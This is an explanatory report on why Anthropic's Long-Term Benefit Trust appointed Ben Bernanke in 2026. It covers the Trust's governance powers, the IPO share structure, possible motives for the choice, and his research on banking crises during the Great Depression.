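# Why Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chose former Fed chair Ben Bernanke

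## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and where does Bernanke fit in it?

On 9 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that its Long-Term Benefit Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke as a member. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014, and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on banks and financial crises.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five trustees who own no stock in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. As a trustee, Bernanke votes on who the directors are and can advise them and the management. Trustees do not sit on the board or run the company, so he has no direct say in which models Anthropic trains or when it releases them. How much influence he has depends on the rules Anthropic outlined in 2023 and on what it added before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

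### How the Trust gets its power

In most large US companies, stockholders elect a board of directors, the board picks and oversees the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everybody else. Anthropic changed this arrangement in two places.

One change is Anthropic's legal form, a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

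When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described a gap in that duty. The law allows directors to weigh the public's interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Members of the public can't, even when they bear the costs of a company's decisions. Economists call these costs externalities, and Anthropic's examples included pollution from factories and systemic financial risk from banks. It expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, including large-scale economic disruption.

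Anthropic also created a stockholder with no money at stake. When it closed a funding round in 2023, it set up a special class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds. Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove the Class T directors, who fill a majority of the board's authorized seats. It has no economic value and generally no vote on anything else. The right to remove directors probably matters as much as the right to elect them, because a director whom the trustees can dismiss has a reason to listen to them between elections.

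The Trust gained its board majority in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the arrangement, describes the schedule. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company hit fundraising milestones. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust's share to four.

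The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which means it exists to achieve an aim, in this case one that mirrors Anthropic's own. An ordinary trust exists for named beneficiaries, such as somebody's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Because a purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce it, and Morley and colleagues gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The general public can't enforce the Trust, even though it exists for their benefit.

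The trustees' second job is to advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about the risks of AI and its effects on society. In 2023 Anthropic expected them to deal with rare, large questions, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks when a rival might get to market first. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees also address the public in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic wants Bernanke in particular to help with its research on how AI is changing the economy.

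Under the 2023 agreement, trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

Sources disagree on whether the Trust can block a decision. Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal wrote that it can block important ones, in an article Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The 2023 accounts describe only a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found the same right in the charter in force that October. Actions that require notice include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. On this reading,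 a trustee who objects has no veto and has to work through the directors the Trust elected.

### Who the Trust's directors are

According to loops, the Trust had filled three of its four seats on Anthropic's board as of 7 October 2026. They were held by Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the Trust did. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

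The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi. The common stockholders elected the Amodeis, and investors with preferred stock elected Razavi. The Trust had the right to a majority, but one seat was empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive generally broke ties.

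KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from 27 October, lists the same three people, with Hastings as lead independent director and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. If the fourth seat is still open, filling it is the most concrete way Bernanke and his colleagues can use their powers.

### How people join the Trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. According to Morley and colleagues, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. But the trustees make the decision, as Anthropic also said when Richard Fontaine joined in 2025. News reports often say that Anthropic "named" a trustee, which is imprecise. Neil Buddy Shah, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar were the other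 trustees when Bernanke joined, so they very likely chose him.

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits. They receive pay only for their time and service.

| Joined | Trustee | Background | What happened since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Still serving, as chair |
| 2023 | Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | Left before July 2026 |
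| 2023 | Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Left before July 2026 |
| 2023 | Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Left before July 2026 |
| 2023 | Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Left before July 2026 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Still serving |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice, California Supreme Court | Left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive |
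| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | Former chair, Federal Reserve | Still serving |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs | Physicist and former dean of science, Harvard | Still serving |

Cuéllar is now Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Stubbs then filled one of two open seats, leaving four trustees and one vacancy. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave the same count on 26 October, the day of the prospectus.

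The prospectus describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In 2023, the AI safety expertise came from Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center works on making AI systems safe. None of the four current trustees comes from that field, although Stubbs uses AI tools in his research and advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI until October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

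In 2023, trustees served one-year terms. Morley and colleagues justified this as a way to make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The rule probably still holds, since loops cited it as current in October 2026. But loops relied on Anthropic's 2023 statement, and the announcement of Bernanke's appointment doesn't mention a term. If the rule still holds, his seat comes up for renewal in July 2027. Trustees can evidently serve more than one term, since Shah has served from the start.

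### What limits the Trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in a sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The Trust kept its right to elect most of the board, but the listing changed who holds power over everything else.

Just before the sale closed, Anthropic was to issue a single new Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of every director the Trust does not pick. Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of those directors and preferred investors elected one. Now the co-founders can decide all three. Like Class T, the Class F share has no economic value, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The co-founders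 also own about 240 million ordinary Class A shares each, by Lichtenberg's account, so their total share of the vote is somewhat above 50.1%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would still keep the Class F vote.

If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F vote, it follows the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Reuters reported that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, an arrangement companies once favored as a defense against hostile takeovers.

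None of this lets the co-founders, by themselves, elect or dismiss the Trust's directors. To do that they would have to change the Trust or override it, and the rules of 2023 offered three routes for making such changes:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. It has that power now, so on the 2023 terms this route has closed.
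- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the rules without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe" because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted a way out if the experiment failed. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust's power grew, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. loops found no such override in the September 2026 charter, which required the Trust's consent even to convert Class T into ordinary stock, and concluded that the override must be in the Trust's own agreement.

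The listing seems to have made it easier to see how the Trust could be overruled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the co-founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably vote using Class E, another new kind of stock, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders and which carries votes only on certain limited matters. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses this stock. Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If both readings are right, the Trust's power is conditional for as long as the founders stay, and it may be greatest well after Bernanke's service ends.

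The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T stock passes to someone who does not share the company's mission, or ceases to exist. Directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but they would no longer answer to trustees.

Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Reuters reported that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. A structure meant to keep the board independent of management has thus allowed a senior manager a formal role in nominations, though the trustees still choose the Class T directors.

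Outsiders could check few of these rules until late October 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. Before then, loops had complained that the Trust's governing agreement was secret, and Francis made the same point in the Wall Street Journal two weeks later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exhibits, which include five charter and bylaw documents (3.1 to 3.5) and the trust and founder agreements (99.1 and 99.2). From the wording of the old charter, loops had also inferred that there was a "Voting Agreement". The Trust appeared to be a party to it, and it might have bound the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing under that name.

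### Central banking for newcomers

A central bank manages a country's money and influences what it costs to borrow. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, raises and lowers short-term interest rates to keep prices stable and employment high, supervises many banks, and lends to banks that run short of cash. Its chair, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for a four-year term, leads the Fed's seven-member Board of Governors and the larger committee that sets interest rates. The chair has only one vote on that committee and has to persuade the other members. The Fed lends to banks because they are more fragile than most firms. Depositors can ask for their money today, while the loans the bank made with it may take years to be repaid. If depositors or other lenders expect a rush to withdraw, each of them does best to get out first, and the resulting panic, or run, can make a sound bank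 fail. Systemic risk is the danger that such trouble spreads from one firm or market to others until the whole financial system stops working, and businesses with no connection to the original problem cannot borrow to pay their staff. A central bank can stop a panic by acting as lender of last resort, which means lending against good collateral when nobody else will. Sound banks can then pay everyone who asks, so people lose their reason to run.

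## What reasons were given for choosing him, and what else might explain the choice?

In its announcement on the day of the appointment, Anthropic said it wanted help working out how AI will affect workers and economies, and the Trust's chair said the Trust wanted someone with a record of independent judgment. Commentators soon suggested other motives, saying that a famous central banker might help Anthropic sell its shares, improve its standing with the US government, or reassure bank regulators alarmed by one of its models. The trustees deliberate in private, so any account of their motives beyond the published reasons is an inference.

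### What the announcement contains

Daniela Amodei, speaking for the company, said that AI may have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history, and that Anthropic has a duty to understand those effects and act on them. Bernanke had studied how economies react to disruption and then steered a very large economy through it. She expected his judgment to make Anthropic better at anticipating and responding to AI's effects on workforces and economies around the world.

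Speaking for the Trust, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised the "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" with which Bernanke had led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis, and said that trustees should meet that standard. He didn't mention AI's economic effects. It makes sense that he mentioned independence, because trustees are supposed to judge Anthropic without taking orders from its managers, much as central bankers are supposed to set interest rates free of political control.

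Bernanke's statement is the most general of the three. He said that AI's potential is enormous, as is "the range of outcomes", and that the result will depend partly on the institutions people build around the technology. He offered to help in any way he could.

Shah made nearly the same point about institutions, as did Chris Liddell when he joined the board earlier in the year. Anthropic quoted Liddell as saying that the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies do. Companies often draft or edit such statements, so the overlap may come from a press office, and single phrases deserve little weight.

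The only task Anthropic has specified for Bernanke is to lend his insight to its economic research, "in addition to other areas" that it did not name. Quartz reported that economic analysis would be his primary contribution, which is a reasonable guess but goes further than Anthropic's statement.

The reasons given for choosing Bernanke don't include financial stability or an investment bubble. The announcement describes his research on banks and his handling of the 2008 crisis, but only as biography and as evidence of good judgment. Nobody quoted in it connects that experience with any danger AI might pose to the financial system. However, Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus about five weeks earlier, which gave it an obvious reason not to mention an AI bubble publicly. The omission therefore shows little about what the trustees discussed.

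### Who brought up a bubble?

Citing the Financial Times, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026) that Bernanke himself was particularly concerned about white-collar jobs, the labor market and the financial risks of the AI investment boom. If so, he named these concerns on the day he joined Anthropic.

Bernanke probably didn't express the worry that heavy spending on AI is feeding a financial bubble. Wallstreetcn's *伯南克加入Anthropic，负责监督信托机构* lists it among the subjects on which he would advise Anthropic. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨貝南奇加盟Anthropic 擔任獨立信託成員* has almost identical wording, so both outlets were probably translating the same original. Neither attributes the worry to Bernanke, and it doesn't appear in his published statement, part of which Singh quoted for Reuters.

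Most likely, the Financial Times described the debates Bernanke was entering, and Yicai's editors attributed that description to him. Yicai could still be right if he spoke to the newspaper separately, but its attribution is unconfirmed. The reported comment about a bubble is weak evidence of why the trustees chose him.

### How Anthropic introduced the other trustees

Anthropic has usually tied a new trustee's field to something AI was changing at the time. When Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025, Anthropic cited the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that democracies should keep the lead in responsible AI development. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) stressed his background in law, governance and international affairs, and Shah spoke of how rapidly governments and institutions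 were adopting AI. Cuéllar had also worked directly on AI policy, co-leading a California working group on the most advanced models.

When Christopher Stubbs joined in October, Daniela Amodei said that AI was starting to transform how people do science, Kahn reported. She praised his record of following the evidence when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field, a reference to his part in discovering that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Anthropic also cited his writing on how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question.

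The economic reason for choosing Bernanke looks ordinary next to these. The three sitting trustees came from global health, national security and law, and the Trust added an economist. Shah's part of the announcement stands out more, because he praised Bernanke for his conduct in a powerful job, whereas he had praised Fontaine and Cuéllar mainly for their subject knowledge. That suggests the trustees wanted more from Bernanke than advice on research, perhaps including help with their decisions about directors.

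An appointment can also coincide with related company news. Wiggers (2025), in *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*, noted that Fontaine's appointment came a day after Anthropic announced models for US national security work. The trustees may have been filling a gap as the company moved into a new area, or the company's publicity staff may have timed the announcement of a decision the trustees had already made. Bernanke's appointment did not coincide with related news. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *诺贝尔经济学奖得主伯南克加入Anthropic，出任长期利益信托受托人* (2026), Anthropic launched Reflect, a feature that helps people review how they use Claude, on the same day.

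The prospectus cover lists the trustees' fields but leaves out economics, although Bernanke had been a trustee for more than three months. Old wording explains the omission better than the idea that his field mattered less than the July announcement implied. Anthropic used a similar list when it introduced the Trust in 2023, and that list fitted the first five trustees well. By October 2026 it was out of date, since it omitted economics and still included AI safety. In July, Anthropic had given a more accurate list: global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

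### What was happening around the appointment

The other explanations depend heavily on timing, so the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 January 2026 | Cuéllar joins the Trust. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson leave, and two of the five seats are empty |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| April | The US Treasury secretary summons bank chiefs over Anthropic's Mythos model |
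| Late May | A funding round values Anthropic at $965 billion |
| Early June | Anthropic confidentially files a draft prospectus |
| Mid-June | The US government imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 after the government lifts the restrictions |
| 9 July | Anthropic announces Bernanke's appointment |
| August | Cuéllar leaves the Trust for an executive job at Anthropic |
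| 21 October | Anthropic announces Stubbs's appointment |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

The timing of the choice proves little, because almost anything Anthropic did in July 2026 would have come shortly after a dispute with the government and shortly before the share sale. The empty seats matter more, since the Trust had been two members short since January and had to find somebody. Anthropic's board had spent a year looking for the first trustees. If the search that led to Bernanke took even half as long, it began before the government's February order, the banking alarm and the June filing.

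The trustees chose Bernanke, but commentators who propose other motives usually attribute them to Anthropic. The company's interests could explain the choice only if the trustees shared them or the company influenced the trustees. The trustees must consult the company, so Quartz overstated the separation when it wrote that trustees are selected independently of management. When Fontaine joined, he mentioned conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei as well as with the Trust, so candidates evidently talk with the company's leaders before they accept.

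Cuéllar was one of the three trustees in office when the Trust chose Bernanke. Less than four weeks after the announcement, he had left to become an executive at Anthropic, the company he had been overseeing. The Harvard Crimson covered the move on 4 August. If he was already discussing the job when the trustees chose Bernanke, he had a personal reason to care what Anthropic's managers wanted. That is only a possibility, and it wouldn't show that the other two trustees deferred to the company.

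### Credibility before the share sale

Wallstreetcn reporter Yang Chen gave this explanation most directly in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*. Yang suggested that bringing in someone who had managed an economic crisis was perhaps a strategic choice to signal sound governance before Anthropic went public. Yang also thought the quality of the company's governance would directly affect the prospects of the offering.

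This explanation is plausible because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, who would not elect most of its directors. Kahn reported that by October critics were saying the Trust and the founders' planned special shares would leave public shareholders little influence over strategy. Many investors know who Bernanke is, even if they have never heard of the Center for a New American Security. They might also expect a former central banker to use the Trust's powers cautiously, which would matter to anyone worried that trustees with no money at stake could damage the business.

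The prospectus offers modest evidence against the explanation that Anthropic wanted Bernanke mainly for his appeal to investors. Its cover, the most prominent place to mention him, doesn't name him and leaves out his field when describing the trustees' expertise. The evidence is only modest because lawyers write these pages conservatively. The next appointment doesn't fit the explanation well either. Five days before publishing the prospectus, Anthropic announced that the Trust had filled another seat with a physicist, who is distinguished but unlikely to sway investors.

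The trustees could have wanted credibility for reasons of their own. The company is free to ignore their advice, and they were about to share power with founders who would hold a majority of the other votes. A colleague whose public objection would make headlines would give them more influence. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) includes a similar argument from the Trust's supporters, who said that ignoring the trustees would do more harm to Anthropic's reputation with Bernanke among them. On this account his fame helps the Trust restrain Anthropic, whereas on Yang's it helps Anthropic sell shares. Both could be true, and the announcement is consistent with either.

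The trustees' records could show which of the two explanations is better supported. If the trustees approached Bernanke before Anthropic decided to go public, the share sale can't have been the main reason. If executives or the company's bankers suggested him, Yang's explanation becomes much stronger.

### Standing with Washington

Yang described Anthropic's conflicts with the US government in the first half of 2026 as part of the background to the appointment. The February order followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides then fought in court. Yang reported that a separate dispute over cybersecurity led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Mythos and Fable models in June. The Next Web thought the appointment fitted Anthropic's habit of courting established institutions, citing its call at a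 G7 summit for a US-led AI coalition and its repeated meetings with senior officials.

Bernanke's reputation in both parties is a weak explanation for the choice. He has that reputation because George W. Bush nominated him to lead the Fed and Barack Obama renominated him, but the disputes were about weapons, surveillance and hacking, on which a monetary economist has no special authority. He had also been out of government for twelve years. Anthropic already had someone better placed in Liddell, a board member who had been a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. When the company wanted an executive to handle its outside relations, it hired Cuéllar.

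The June dispute is especially unlikely to have prompted the choice. Anthropic announced the appointment less than a month after the controls began and eight days after it restored access to Fable 5, which left little time to find, vet and persuade a new trustee. The Pentagon dispute began early enough that it could have played a part. Evidence that Bernanke had spoken to officials on Anthropic's behalf would make this explanation more plausible, although lobbying for the company would seem inconsistent with the independence that Shah praised.

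### Reassurance for bank regulators

Bernanke's background fits much better here. In April, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of large banks because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms about the risk, and the Bank of England planned to meet bank and insurance executives. Anthropic had initially released the model to only a few large technology and finance companies, including JPMorgan Chase.

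The Next Web linked these concerns to the appointment. Noting that regulators saw Mythos as a possible source of systemic risk, it interpreted the choice of someone who had managed a financial meltdown as a bid for credibility on that subject. The article also mentions a $1.5 billion "pipeline into Wall Street" that Anthropic had built, which suggests that the company also had a commercial reason to seek that credibility. Banks were customers as well as potential victims, and their supervisors could influence how freely they used Claude.

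TMTPOST's essay on the appointment made a broader argument about systemic risk. It called advanced AI a "macroeconomic variable" and argued that people's main worries about it were moving from abstract technical scenarios to unstable markets, lost jobs and damage to financial infrastructure. On that view, Anthropic chose Bernanke because he had spent his career studying how trouble spreads. His career does fit that explanation, but TMTPOST inferred the motive from it, and neither Amodei nor Shah gave it as a reason.

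The announcement doesn't mention cybersecurity or the safety of banks, and the task it describes for Bernanke is economic research. This is strange if the aim was to reassure regulators, because an obvious way to do that would be to tell them that a former supervisor was going to examine the problem. Perhaps Anthropic told them privately, or didn't want to draw more attention to Mythos while it prepared to sell shares. A record of Bernanke working with central banks on the model would support the idea that he was chosen to reassure regulators. Finding that he spent his time on labor markets would count against it, though his name alone might still have been meant to help.

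### Reactions to the news

Miao Zheng, one of the most enthusiastic commentators, wrote in Huxiu that the appointment raised Anthropic's standing and that its share sale now looked unstoppable. Miao also thought Bernanke's research suited the company's interests. Bernanke had shown how local trouble can spread through a whole economy, and Anthropic was asking how AI would change the way an economy works as well as which jobs it would replace. But Miao wondered whether a 72-year-old economist was a good fit for an AI company, and noted that the Trust had no technical AI expert.

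The skeptics in The Next Web's report were unnamed, and they criticized the Trust more than Bernanke. They doubted that structures of this kind constrain companies much in practice. The article's example was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after staff and investors revolted. The Next Web also said the Trust could name only some directors, which understates its power. The trustees can appoint and remove a majority of the board, as Singh reported the same day. Anthropic may have encouraged the misunderstanding, since its announcement mentions only the authority to appoint "members" of the board.

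The Next Web called the appointment "both substance and signal" and proposed to judge it by the models Anthropic releases. That test is hard to apply to one trustee. If Anthropic delays or withholds a model, it might be following Bernanke's advice or the view of a director he helped elect, or management might have made the same decision anyway.

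## What did Bernanke discover about financial crises?

Anthropic's announcement cited Bernanke's research on banks as evidence of his judgment, but hardly described what he had found. His central finding is that a financial crisis makes borrowing harder and more expensive, which damages the economy beyond any harm from a shrinking money supply. He first argued this in the early 1980s, in a study of the Great Depression. He and his coauthors then developed it into a general theory of credit, and in 2018 he returned to the subject to explain the crisis he had faced as chair of the Fed. Most economists now accept that credit matters in a slump, but they disagree about how much it contributed to the Depression and to the recession after 2007.

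### The explanation he inherited

US industrial production fell by more than half between the summer of 1929 and March 1933. Banks failed in waves over the same period, with 5.6% failing in 1930, 10.5% in 1931, 7.8% in 1932 and 12.9% in 1933. After failures and mergers, about half as many banks were operating at the end of 1933 as in 1929.

In their 1963 history of US money, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave the leading account of how the two collapses were connected. Most money is bank deposits, and banks keep only a fraction of those deposits in cash. They lend out the rest, much of which ends up as deposits at other banks, so one dollar of cash supports several dollars of money. When frightened depositors demand cash, the process runs in reverse and the money supply shrinks. The Fed could have created enough new cash to make up the difference, but it didn't. Prices fell 24% between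 1929 and 1933 as a result, according to the Cato Institute's summary of their argument.

Bernanke agreed that the fall in the money supply mattered but thought it didn't explain how long the Depression lasted or how deep it was. In the theories of the time, a fall in the money supply hurt output only until prices and wages adjusted, which should not have taken most of a decade. The fall also looked too small to account for the drop in production.

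### What the economy loses when a bank fails

In *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* (1983), Bernanke, then 29 and teaching at Stanford, proposed an additional link between the banks and the slump. His argument starts from what banks do, which is to tell good borrowers from bad ones. In his simplified version, a good borrower has a worthwhile project, while a bad borrower only pretends to have one, spends the money and defaults. Telling them apart takes expertise and long acquaintance with customers. Bernanke used the term "cost of credit intermediation" for the total expense of getting money from savers to good borrowers, including screening, monitoring and the losses that bad borrowers cause.

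When a bank closes, its knowledge of its customers is lost or scattered. A central bank can replace the missing money fairly quickly, but a new lender may need years to learn which local farmers and shopkeepers repay their debts. The surviving banks also lend less because they fear runs and prefer to hold assets they can sell immediately.

Borrowers were also in trouble, because their debts were fixed in dollars while their incomes and the prices of what they sold were falling. Debt payments rose from 9% of national income in 1929 to 19.8% in 1932–33. At the beginning of 1933, the owners of 45% of US farms were behind on their mortgages. A borrower in this position has little collateral to offer, and a lender can't easily tell whether a new loan would pay for a sound project or merely delay a bankruptcy. Many lenders stopped lending to such borrowers, including some who would have repaid.

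The timing of the fall in lending fits this account. Bank loans hardly declined before October 1930, even though industrial production had already dropped by about a quarter. They began a long contraction with the first banking crisis that November. In October 1931, the worst month for bank failures before the government closed all the banks in March 1933, the net reduction in bank loans equaled 31% of that month's personal income. Investors also became much more wary of risk. The gap between the yields on medium-grade corporate bonds and government bonds widened from about 2.5 percentage points in 1929–30 to nearly 8 in mid-1932.

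Bernanke thought the credit squeeze deepened the Depression mainly by reducing demand. Households, farmers and small businesses depended on banks, and when they couldn't borrow, or could do so only at a high price, they bought less. He didn't think the crisis had left American industry unable to produce, because most large corporations had enough cash to pay for any expansion they wanted.

### How he tested it

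The test used monthly US data from January 1919 to December 1941. Bernanke first isolated "money shocks", growth in the money supply that could not be predicted from recent changes in money, prices and production. He then estimated how these shocks affected the growth of industrial production, and used the result to simulate output between mid-1930 and March 1933. The simulation reproduced no more than half of the actual fall in output. He got the same result when he used unexpected changes in prices instead.

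Next he added two measures of financial trouble, the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing businesses. The sample for this step began in 1921 because there were no monthly figures on bank failures before then. Output growth fell when failures rose, and the estimated effects of money stayed about the same. This suggests that failures added to the monetary explanation rather than replacing it. The simulation's mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, fell by about half, making the typical miss about 30% smaller.

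Some of his other measures fitted even better. Equations that used the gap in bond yields cut the error by 90 to 95%. But investors who expect a slump will sell risky bonds before it arrives, so much of that fit probably reflects their forecasts. To correct for this, Bernanke kept only the part of the yield gap that bank and business failures could explain. The remaining effect was weaker but still statistically significant.

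March 1933 could have distorted Bernanke's main result. Banks suspended that month held seven times the deposits of those suspended in the next worst month, largely because the government had ordered every bank to close. Bernanke thought an official closure caused less fear than a spontaneous one, so he counted only 15% of that month's deposits in suspended banks. His estimates grew larger when he gave the month more weight and remained significant when he gave it less.

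Causation is harder to establish. If depositors rushed to withdraw their money because they could see that production was about to fall, bank failures would predict the slump without causing it. Bernanke acknowledged this, but replied that many of the runs followed events with little connection to US industry, such as a scandal at a large New York bank, the collapse of Austria's biggest bank and Britain's departure from the gold standard. His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the damage those runs caused.

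The economists Gary Richardson and William Troost published better evidence in 2009. They compared the two halves of Mississippi, which belong to different Federal Reserve districts. During the panic of late 1930, the Atlanta Fed lent freely to banks in trouble, and the St. Louis Fed did not. Fewer banks failed in Atlanta's half of the state, and wholesale trade held up better there. Both halves used the same currency and had similar economies, so neither the national money supply nor a gloomy forecast explains the difference well.

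In *Ben Bernanke*, a post on his blog TheMoneyIllusion, the economist Scott Sumner based another objection on Bernanke's own reasoning, citing the passage about large corporations having plenty of cash. If the banking crises mostly reduced demand, Sumner argued, then the real cause of the Depression was the fall in total spending measured in dollars, which monetary policy can influence. This is partly persuasive, because a sufficiently determined Fed might have made up for much of the lost borrowing. But it doesn't refute the claim that bank failures were one reason spending fell.

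Bernanke was more confident that credit could explain the length of the Depression. Restoring the money supply is quick compared with rebuilding relationships between lenders and borrowers or waiting for bankrupt households to recover. Life insurance companies made $525 million in mortgage loans in 1929 and $10 million in 1933. In a survey covering 1933 to 1938, 30.2% of the smallest manufacturers that normally relied on banks said that banks had refused or restricted their credit, compared with 3.2% of the largest. He estimated that the US financial system was impaired for about five years, from the beginning of 1931 to the end of 1935. He did not claim to have explained how the downturn began in 1929.

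### Comparing 24 countries

In the United States, prices fell and banks failed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. In *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression* (1991), Bernanke and the historian Harold James looked for countries where prices fell but the banks survived. They assembled annual figures for 24 countries, mostly European, from 1930 to 1936.

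Prices fell almost everywhere because most of these countries were on the gold standard, under which a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold. A country losing gold had to reduce its money supply to keep that promise. A country gaining gold was supposed to expand its money supply, but nothing forced it to. The United States and France, which together held close to 60% of the world's monetary gold, both tightened money in 1928–29, and other countries then had to tighten as well.

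Leaving the gold standard helped economies a great deal. Between 1932 and 1935, industrial production grew about seven percentage points a year faster in countries that had left than in those that hadn't. Leaving also seems to have protected the banks. Bernanke and James found virtually no serious banking panics in any country after it had abandoned gold, although most governments had also reformed their banks by then.

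They then divided the countries by whether their banks had suffered a serious crisis. The two groups looked much alike in 1930, before most of the panics, but had diverged by 1932.

| Average change over the year | 11 countries with serious banking crises | 13 countries without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices, 1930 | −13% | −12% |
| Industrial production, 1930 | −8% | −6% |
| Industrial production, 1932 | −16% | −2% |

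Money alone can't easily explain this difference, since prices fell by such similar amounts in 1930. In a more formal analysis that allowed for changes in prices, exports, wages and central bank interest rates, each month of banking panic was also associated with about 1.4 percentage points less growth in industrial production that year, or more than 16 points for a full year of panic.

The estimate depends on some judgment calls. Bernanke and James decided from historical accounts which crises were serious, and they assumed that a crisis with no clear end lasted for a year after its worst point. The results held up when they left out the United States, then Germany and Austria, then all of eastern Europe. The results held up less well when they measured each panic's severity by how much money people withdrew, because of Romania. Depositors there withdrew money on an enormous scale in 1931,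 yet industrial production rose by 5% that year. The crisis didn't peak until the fall, however, and production fell by 14% in 1932.

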